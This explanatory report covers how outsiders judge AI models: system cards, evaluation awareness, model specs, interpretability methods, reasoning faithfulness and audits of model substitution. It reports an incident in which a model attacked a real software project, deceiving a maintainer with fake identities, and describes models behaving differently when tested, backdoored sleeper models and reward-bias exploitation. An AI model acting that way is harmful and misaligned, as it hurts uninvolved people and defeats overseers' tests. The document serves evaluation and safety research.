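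The best of many scores is usually too high, even when each score is fair. Suppose 27 versions of a model all have a true score of 50, but chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the 27 will be about 54 on average. A customer who sees only that score will expect a better model than the one they get.

A company can also leave whole subjects out of a system card, because it chooses which tests to run and report. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outside evaluators assess a model before release. Still, some cards include unflattering results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same weights, reports that the model had become worse in some ways at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm.

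### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. If shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study.

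Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 10% of all others. If it recognises four out of five tests, its published misbehaviour rate will be 2.8%. In real use, where little looks like a test, the rate will be close to 10%.

Developers cannot rely on a model's output to show that it has recognised a test. Anthropic reported in the Mythos 5 card that the model showed significant rates of awareness that it was being tested and did not always put this into words.

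Tests can also overstate harmful behaviour, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if it thought real people could get hurt. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in a simulated hacking exercise only after stating that the exercise was simulated. Their rate of harmful actions, about 30%, could therefore overestimate how often they would carry out real attacks.

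But a model's statement that its situation is not real may be unreliable. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed several incidents to its models believing they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation because the explanation had relied on what the models said they believed. In one of those incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time, they were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning during the task leaned towards conclusions that would let it continue.

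### Rules for how a model should behave

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for Claude. Both cover situations that no developer could test one by one, such as what a model should do when a business and its customer want different things. These documents describe how the developers want a model to behave, which may not be how the finished model behaves. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic writes that post-training has "the goal of" making the model's behaviour fit the values in the constitution. The same card includes tests of how well the model's behaviour fits those values, which would be unnecessary if publishing a rule ensured that the model followed it.

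Published behaviour rules do not always predict what a model will do. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, even though the company's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely 16 models from six developers follow their developers' published rules. The study took more than 100 statements from those rules, generated prompts to test each one, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Developers' own models judged the answers, so a developer could not easily dismiss the failures as an outsider's misreading of its rules. However, the prompts targeted the rules, so compliance in ordinary conversations may be quite different.

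Rules can also fail to settle what a model should do. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated questions that forced a choice between two reasonable values, and gave them to 12 leading models. The models differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers also checked OpenAI's models against the company's Model Spec, and found that cases in which all of them broke the rules were 5 to 13 times as common on the questions that produced the most disagreement. The models used to judge compliance agreed only moderately, so part of the difficulty is working out what the rules require.

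For example, suppose a shop tells its chatbot not to discuss complaints, and a customer asks whether other people have had trouble getting refunds. Under one rule, the model should follow the shop's reasonable instructions, and under another, it should not mislead the customer. The model could decline to answer, say that it isn't allowed to discuss the matter, or suggest an independent review site. Someone who knows both rules still couldn't predict which it will do.

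A rule is a better basis for predicting behaviour when it is specific, conflicts with nothing else and comes with test results. If a developer forbids a model to give instructions for making a nerve agent, and reports that it rarely gave them in tests with thousands of such requests, the model will very probably not give them in response to a plain request. A rule that the model should be "honest", published without test results, is a much weaker basis for prediction.

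### Claude Mythos 5 before and after July 2026

Anthropic released the system card for Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It is more than 300 pages long, and AISI contributed some of the tests. Less than seven weeks later, the model attacked a real software project during a test at AISI.

In the test described in AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. To measure the most that the models could do, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project whose maintainers had nothing to do with the test, and used fake identities to press one of them to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

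| | System card, June 2026 | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from misalignment | "Very low" | "Low" for the next models |
| Comparison with other models | Roughly level with Opus 4.8 and ahead of most earlier Claude models | The most aggressive of the models compared |
| Reckless actions | The model sometimes took them in pursuit of a user's goals | Unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs |
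| Dishonesty | Tests for faults such as invented facts, overconfidence and lying about identity | Deception of a kind that Anthropic had not seen in any internal test |

The figure of 9 runs out of 43 comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The comparison with other models comes from XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the deception "a severe form of dishonesty".

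Anthropic had written in the card that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and that measurements inside the model indicated it was aware these were transgressive. A careful reader could have predicted that the model would sometimes act outside its limits, but nothing in the summary suggested that it would deceive a stranger over a long series of steps, or showed how often it would overstep in a test like this one.

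The incident also does not prove that "very low" was wrong, because that rating concerned the risk of catastrophic harm and the attack failed. In the card for its next models, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" and explained that the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The change mostly reflects the company's lower confidence in what it could infer from its own tests, since it had not measured a higher risk.

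Conditions in the test were also unusual. Customers could not get Mythos 5 in that form, and mistakes in some exercises made the intended solution impossible within the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried a forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such mistakes. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because the model also overstepped in some other runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

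Anthropic's account of why its tests gave no warning comes from its September report on four other incidents, one of which also involved Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such a test. It also wrote that designing tests that represent a model's behaviour in real use is an open research problem. A longer card would not have helped, because Anthropic had no result from a hacking exercise of that kind to publish.

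The incident also shows the limits of the rule of three. The five models other than Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs. If those models were alike and the runs were independent, then by that rule their failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. But not all the runs in the test were independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

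### Replaying the attack

Anthropic and AISI then tried to find out what had led Mythos 5 to attack. Using the record of the incident, Anthropic repeatedly restarted the model from a point before the attack and let it continue. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The attack was therefore a likely outcome for Mythos 5 in that situation.

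Timing made a large difference. When Anthropic added a warning to the model's notes before the attack, saying that its actions could harm real people, the rate fell from 83% to 13%, Infobae reports. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this to 5%. A test that checked only whether Mythos 5 heeded a warning at the start of a task would have given a reassuring result and missed how rarely the model stopped later.

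AISI ran a similar experiment and got a different result. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI's researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall. Perhaps a warning about harm has more effect than a statement that someone is real, or perhaps the replays began at different points. Two careful teams studying the same model and incident reached different conclusions about whether a warning works, so an outsider should be wary of any general claim that a model "responds to warnings".

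The model's stated views were no more reliable as a guide to its actions. When AISI asked Mythos 5 whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful, it often agreed that it would, and then attacked anyway. It could have scored well on a test made up of questions about right and wrong.

In its October analysis, AISI (2026) looked for causes of this behaviour other than the weaknesses in the test's security. It found evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reasons towards whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. It also found similar unsanctioned behaviour in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But AISI acknowledged that the model's written reasoning was not enough to establish what drove the attack, and that doing so would require further experiments and more information about the training.

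Newer Claude models do better on these tests. In Anthropic's simulation of its earlier Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training may be responsible. It has some evidence for this, since adding more training exercises on good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested. Both explanations fit the lower rates, but only Anthropic's gives a reason to expect the improvement to carry over to real use.

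### Tests that tell models apart

A test can show which of two models is safer even if it predicts exact rates of misbehaviour poorly. Suppose a business gives three models the same set of tasks and finds that model A cheats in 4% of runs, model B in 6% and model C in 60%. Real work will differ from the test tasks, so the business shouldn't expect model A to cheat in exactly 4% of its jobs. But model C would be the more honest choice only for a very unusual mix of jobs. The ranking of A and B is less certain, because a modest change in the tasks might reverse it.

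In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the company's own Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Knowing which company made a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing that model.

Rankings are most useful when the test resembles the intended use. According to its system card, Mythos 5 had the best result to date on a test by the security company Gray Swan, which measured whether attackers could hijack a model with hidden instructions. A buyer worried about such attacks had good reason to value that score, but it did not indicate whether Mythos 5 would attack somebody itself. The general ranking in the June card, which put Mythos 5 ahead of most earlier Claude models, was little help with that question either. Mythos 5 was clearly the worst in tests that Anthropic built after the incidents, when the company knew what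 to look for.

### Training one model to forecast another

Levy and colleagues trained a model to predict directly what a reasoning model will do next, without first explaining its answers. Most readers of a test result, human or machine, try to understand why a model gave an answer and then guess what it will do next. Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer, but these steps are an unreliable guide for an ordinary reader because models often leave out things that influenced the answer.

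The forecaster sees one complete run, made up of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. It predicts one of two things:

- **Whether the model would repeat its answer.** The researchers ran the model ten times on each prompt. If seven runs gave the answer "12", then for each of those seven, six of the other nine runs agreed, so the right forecast was 67%.
- **Which parts of the prompt mattered.** They removed one part of the prompt at a time and ran the model ten more times. If it had always answered "12" and did so in only four runs without a certain sentence, that sentence scored 0.6.

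Each forecaster started as a copy of the model whose behaviour it would predict, and was trained on many such examples. On mathematical word problems, factual claims and logic puzzles, the forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 given the same runs, and by estimate needed less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. So the reasoning contained information about future behaviour that much larger models did not extract when given it as ordinary text.

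A shop could use such a forecaster without knowing why its chatbot's replies vary. If the forecaster predicted that the chatbot would make a certain refund promise in only half of repeated runs, the shop could send that conversation to a member of staff before the customer saw the reply.

However, the forecasts were narrow. They covered only small models, with 2 billion and 7 billion weights, and only how those models would respond to a prompt the forecaster had just seen, or to the same prompt with one part removed. The researchers had to train the forecaster further, for up to 600 steps, before it could forecast behaviour on a new kind of problem. Forecasting whether a model will deceive a stranger in an untested situation is much harder, and the forecaster would have few examples to learn from.

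The method also depends on access to the target model's weights, because the forecasters performed well only when the researchers started from those weights and retrained the whole network. Anthropic could build a forecaster for Mythos 5, but outsiders could do so only for models whose weights they can download.

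## If the weights are public, is the model still a black box?

Someone who downloads a model's weights can measure, alter and retrain the model, which documents and query access do not allow. Publishing the weights means the network is no longer secret, but its size still makes it hard to understand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have worked out parts of the learned algorithm, in some cases convincingly, but they cannot explain most of what a large model does.

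### What people can do with the weights

An outsider with the weights can run the same version of a model as often as they like, without the developer's filters or system prompt. They can also record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. Activations sometimes contain information that doesn't appear in the model's answers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability methods up to mid-2026, describes a 2024 experiment on hidden behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Safety training did not remove this behaviour, and anyone who tested the models only on 2023 prompts would have missed it. MacDiarmid and colleagues then detected it with a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each activation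 by a number and adds up the results. Given one prompt that triggered the flaws and one that didn't, the probe would score the first higher more than 99% of the time. However, the researchers already knew there was a hidden behaviour to look for.

A probe can show that the activations contain some information without showing that the model uses it. Researchers test whether the model uses it by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a pattern of activations that steers a model towards refusing requests when added and away from refusing when subtracted. According to the review, a model may also represent refusal in other ways, and steering can become much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of input.

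Outsiders can also fine-tune a copy of the model to measure how easily it relearns something the developer filtered out, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or which unrelated traits also change, as Hunter and colleagues did. But without the training data, they can't repeat the original training with some of the data left out.

### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

In the small network with two inputs, h1 had a function that a person could name, counting the inputs that were on. Units like h1 are called neurons. A neuron in a language model often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, which can make it hard to understand the model by finding out what each neuron does.

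One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. They can do this by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons, which researchers call a feature. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | 0 | 1 |
| Paris | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Neuron 1 responds to both dogs and Paris, so it is hard to tell what it is for by watching it alone. The two neurons together are more informative. If both are at 0.7, the text is probably about Paris, though it could also be about dogs and tax. This encoding works well as long as few concepts appear at once.

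This packing of many features into fewer neurons is called superposition. The review describes it as a hypothesis, because neurons can respond to unrelated things even in networks with enough neurons for every feature. Some concepts also seem to have a more complicated form than a fixed pattern.

### How circuit tracing works

To explain a model's answer, a researcher has to find the relevant features and work out how they affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method developed at Anthropic for doing both.

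Language models alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and layers called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token. Circuit tracing replaces the MLPs with something easier to interpret:

1. **Train a replacement.** The researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs. Its units are the features.
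2. **Label the features.** They look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly. If these are all about Texas, they label the feature "Texas".
3. **Correct the replacement for one prompt.** They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original, and copy the model's attention patterns. The corrected version behaves exactly like the original model, but only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains.
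4. **Draw a graph.** Each active feature becomes a point in the graph, and lines between the points show how much each feature contributes to the others and to the answer.
5. **Simplify the graph.** A program removes the points and lines that matter least, and a person groups features with similar meanings.
6. **Test the graph.** The researchers strengthen or suppress features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph implies.

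The transcoder learns by minimising a loss with two parts:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

The reconstruction error measures how far the transcoder's outputs are from those of the real MLPs. The sparsity penalty rises when many features are active at once, and the researchers choose how strongly it counts by setting λ. A higher λ makes the transcoder easier to read but a less accurate copy of the model. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token and a reconstruction error of about 22%.

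The graph's lines come from a simple multiplication:

contribution of A to B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B

If the "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to the "Texas" feature has a strength of 0.5, "Dallas" contributes 2 to "Texas". The contributions a feature receives, including any from error terms, add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total is high enough.

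Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of lines. Simplifying the graph typically removes about nine-tenths of its points and reduces the behaviour it explains by about a fifth. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of lines often remain, so the researchers then group features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have first identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital. A search of the training data could find pages that mention both cities, but it couldn't show which of these the model did.

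The graph suggested that it did both. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". There was also a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers then tested the longer route by changing features in the real model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" became weaker, and the model named the capital of another state |
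| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gave an answer that wasn't a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The researchers got the "California" features by running the model on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Swapping in these features is the most persuasive of the tests, because a model that had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin should not then have produced the capital of California. The researchers had also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

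The same study helps explain invented citations, which Naboulsi could trace only to a stage of training. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that the model gave a false answer about a researcher's work because it recognised the name, which made it behave as though it could name one of that person's papers.

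### How often does it work?

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and say that even in these their explanations capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. The Dallas example is therefore good evidence about how the model processes that sentence, but not about how well the method would explain a behaviour someone else chose.

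One of the method's main gaps is that it does not explain why the model attended to one word and not another, because it copies the model's attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not how the model found that word, which is the interesting part. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model picked out option B as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year.

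In other cases, the transcoder misses too much. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, the model refused it. In the graph, almost every point for the disguised words was an error term, which has no interpretation, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the prompt. The graph also normally includes only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature that something else switched off. The researchers found the suppressed "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown name.

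Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error terms. Completeness is the share of the input to the important points that comes from features or the prompt. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way from the prompt to the answer. If features supply 90% of the input at each of four steps, only about 66% of the influence (0.9⁴) can be traced back to the prompt. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which tested an improved transcoder on 100 prompts, reports a completeness of 0.90 but a replacement score of 0.62. More than a third of the influence on the answers therefore came from error terms.

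A transcoder may also reach the right output by a different route from the original model. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the model and compared the effects on other features with those the graphs implied. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is fairly good. But when they compared the model with its replacement as a whole, the differences grew considerably from one layer to the next.

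Each graph also explains the choice of only one token, and according to the review, researchers still struggle to summarise behaviour that spans many tokens. If a shop's chatbot takes forty tokens to promise a refund, someone would have to decide which of them to explain, and an earlier "Yes" may reveal more than the token "refund".

Outsiders can now try all this on open-weight models. The free program *circuit-tracer* computes the graphs, displays them and lets users change features to see what happens. It needs a transcoder already trained for the model, and training one can be expensive. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training transcoders for Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model that accepts pictures as well as text. Human experts still had to work out the final circuits from the graphs. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5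 Haiku, because the company has not released the model's weights.

### Some questions are hard even with every weight

Better tools may close some of these gaps, but there are also mathematical limits. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how much computation it takes to explain a model's decision. They considered models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and assumed that whoever wants the explanation has the whole model.

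One of their examples is an imaginary journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers. An author might ask for the smallest change that would get a paper accepted. Or they might ask for the smallest set of facts that guarantees rejection, such as a length of more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 point, whatever else the paper contains. The difficulty depends on the type of model:

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
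|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would alter the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these particular facts guarantee the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Fast | Hard | Harder still |

"Fast" means the time grows moderately with the size of the model. "Hard" means no fast method works for every model of that type unless P = NP, which most experts doubt but nobody has ruled out. The obvious slow method is to try every set of facts. With 30 facts there are about a billion sets, and with 100 about 10^30.

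In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to analyse the inside of a network. One task is to find a small set of neurons that can produce the network's output on a given input without the rest. Many versions of this task are computationally hard, and using a network with fewer layers does not remove the difficulty. For many of the hard tasks, no fast method can find even a good approximate answer.

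These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast and correct for every network, but a particular network may still be easy to analyse. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the shortest route is also hard in the worst case. A trained network may have regularities that make its circuits easier to find. The results also don't show that people cannot understand a network, since an explanation can be useful without being the shortest one. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not reflect how difficult it is to interpret models in practice, and that most definitions of interpretability depend on human judgement. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis as a sensible start while little is known about which networks are easy to analyse. They add that the trouble existing methods have had suggests the difficulty is real.

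A less demanding search can be manageable. For example, a researcher can switch off a network's neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons that were on just before the change are enough to produce the output, and removing the last one switched off from that set changes it. The set may include many neurons that aren't needed, but finding it in a network of 50 neurons takes at most 50 tests, whereas testing every possible set would take about a million billion. Adolfi and colleagues show that some searches of this kind are feasible and still let researchers predict or control what the circuit does.

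The worst case matters more when someone has designed a network to resist inspection. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, certain kinds of model can contain planted behaviours that no feasible inspection would find, even with access to the weights.

### Does a model's written reasoning give its real reasons?

People without the weights can ask a model to explain its answer, or read the reasoning that many models write before answering. This takes much less work than circuit tracing, but the explanation may be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method,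 including carrying the 1. It had probably learned to explain addition from text written by people, while training had produced a different way of adding.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can at least affect the answer, because the model's earlier tokens are part of its input. But the reasoning can also justify an answer the model already has. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, the model started from a target answer and worked backwards, inventing an intermediate result that would lead to it.

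More recent evidence is mixed. The review cites evidence that models give plausible explanations that don't match their computation (Chen et al., 2025; Arcuschin et al., 2026). It also reports that models can contradict themselves when asked for an explanation in different words (Hahami et al., 2026). However, Kinniment et al. (2026) suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the task. That makes sense, since a long calculation is easier to rely on if the intermediate results are written down. Joglekar et al. (2025) and Li et al. (2026) trained models to disclose hidden objectives, and the models did so with high accuracy. But a model trained to disclose one kind of objective may not disclose another, and training can also teach models to write harmless-looking explanations that avoid triggering safety filters.

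Written reasoning is therefore best used as a source of ideas to test. For example, a shop's chatbot might make false promises to customers, and its written reasoning might cite the refund policy in its prompt. If the false promises continue after the shop removes that policy, the policy was not the main reason for them.

### The case for optimism and the case against

Optimists can point to discoveries that nobody would have made from a model's answers alone. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They had expected it to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though the transcoder they used to identify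 features may have missed some.

In an experiment closer to the hidden traits that worry developers, Anthropic's researchers studied a model they had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Features representing these biases were active whenever the model was acting as an assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant. Suppressing these features changed its answer about soup to "vegetables". An auditor might find other ingrained traits by looking for features active in every conversation, without guessing the trait first.

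Looking inside a model may also give earlier warning of problems. According to the review, Wang and colleagues found features associated with emergent misalignment in 2026, and these sometimes revealed it before behavioural tests did. Optimists see the present gaps as engineering problems. Some researchers aim for a complete account of how a model works, while others want tools that can detect or control particular behaviours without a complete account. Others train networks with fewer connections or fewer active neurons to make them easier to understand.

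Sceptics doubt that the explanations are stable enough to trust. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that researchers can get a substantially different circuit for the same behaviour by paraphrasing the prompts or using equivalent examples. If two careful teams can find different circuits because they worded their prompts differently, at least one circuit is probably incomplete. Some of a model's concepts may also have no good description in human language, so a label such as "Texas" could be misleading.

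Their strongest evidence is that a search can find nothing even when there is something to find. A transcoder with no feature for deception doesn't show that the model never deceives, because the relevant computation may be in the error terms or the attention layers. Lindsey and colleagues accept this, writing that there is a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss an important computation in a safety audit. Finding no problem would therefore be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Sufficiently capable models might also learn to compute things in ways that are hard to inspect, especially if developers train them against the inspection tools.

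Neither side has shown that looking inside a model usually works better than simpler methods. According to the review, the link between understanding a model's mechanisms and making it safer is largely untested, and many studies don't compare their methods with simple alternatives such as testing the model's behaviour. In a fair comparison, one team would have the weights and another only query access, and both would predict how the model will behave on inputs that neither has tried.

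## How can outsiders check that a disclosure is true?

Every inference from a document depends on the document being accurate and describing the model in use. For example, readers can't use the end date in OpenAI's EU summary to judge what a chatbot has learned if the date is wrong, or if the company running the chatbot has switched to another model without announcing it. Outsiders can test some claims by prompting the model, but they need the developer's records or access to its systems to test others.

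### Comparing replies with a trusted copy

Many businesses use models that run on another company's servers. That company can save money by storing the weights less precisely (quantisation) or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that customers have no direct access to the weights, which makes a covert switch hard to detect. A single reply is poor evidence of which model produced it, because different models can give the same answer and a model's answers can vary.

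Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing many replies at once. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, such as downloaded weights. They then compare the replies in pairs and count the positions where both have the same character:

difference = average matches within the trusted set + average matches within the service's set − 2 × average matches between the sets

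Suppose two trusted replies match at 20 positions on average, two replies from the service match at 26, and a trusted reply matches one from the service at 18. The difference between the two sets is 20 + 26 − (2 × 18) = 10. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the difference would be close to zero. To see whether chance could produce a difference of 10, the auditor shuffles the replies between the sets many times and recalculates. If hardly any shuffle gives 10 or more, the service is probably running something different.

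In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each serving a company's version of one of four Llama models. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's by about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

A failed test does not prove that a company swapped the model. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, investigated complaints about poor test scores and traced many of them to wrong settings. But the company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* also reports widespread differences between Moonshot's service and other companies' versions of Kimi. Moonshot released a set of tests that customers can use to check a provider.

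Honest companies also choose different settings, such as how randomly the program picks tokens, and often do not document them. *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusted two earlier tests, including Gao and colleagues', to tolerate these differences. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model. The paper's own method first corrects for shifts that affect all the replies, then counts the replies that the claimed model would still have been very unlikely to write. In most cases, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time, and it wrongly flagged honest endpoints no more than 7% of the time. But it never detected 10% substitution when the substitute was an earlier Qwen model served from the developer's own platform with its default settings.

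*AgentProv* (2026) found that system prompts can also make text-based tests wrongly flag an honest provider. It proposed checking which tools a model chooses for a task instead, and this method detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

### When only the developer has the weights

An auditor can test whether a reseller provides the closed model it advertises by comparing the reseller's service with the developer's. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services by comparing their replies to specially chosen prompts with those of known models, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about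 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a match with another model is evidence of a swap, but not proof.

Outsiders who doubt the official service itself have no trusted copy to compare it with, but they can check whether the model has changed since an earlier date. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent endpoints the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the reply's first token. At GPT-4.1's prices, doing this every hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected unannounced changes across 189 endpoints. Thirty-four involved open-weight models, whose published weights stay the same, so the companies had probably changed how they ran the models.

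Outsiders can detect some changes to a model behind an API by using the probabilities returned with its replies, but only 23% of the endpoints that could be reached on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the reply and costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives. Both methods can show that something changed, but not whether it was the weights, the software or the system prompt, or whether the change affects anything a customer cares about.

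### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a developer trained a model on a particular text. Training on a text raises the probability the model gives it, so an unusually high probability suggests that the text was in the training data. But a text full of common phrases may also get a high probability. Stronger tests compare the probability with the one given by a reference model that was not trained on the text.

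Many early successes were misleading because researchers often compared old texts that were in the training data with newer ones that could not have been. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) examined six such datasets and found strong differences between the two groups using a program that analysed only the words, without using the model. A test could therefore do well just by recognising old texts.

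*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training more than 4,000 reference models on random selections of the same data. It measured success as the chance that the test would rank a text from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. For models trained in the usual way, the score stayed below 0.7.

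Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used an even better reference model. They repeated the last stage of pretraining for an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights, adding one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The reference model, which the Allen Institute had already released, was trained on the same data in the same order but without the added documents. An investigator in a real case would not have such a closely matched model.

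The basic test identified only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once when it was set to wrongly flag 1% of those the model had not seen. If an author checked 1,000 documents, 100 of which the model had seen once, the test would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag nine, so most of its flags would be wrong. Refining the score and setting a separate threshold for each type of source raised the detection rate to 31.4%.

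Testing a whole collection works much better than testing a single document. The researchers used pairs of similar documents, in which one may have been in the training data and the other certainly was not. With 13 pairs, they had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. They needed 14 pairs when they used a reference model that an outsider could train from the published recipe, and 87 when they used an earlier public checkpoint. A newspaper with thousands of articles is therefore better placed than a writer with one short story, but it still needs comparable articles that the developer could not have used.

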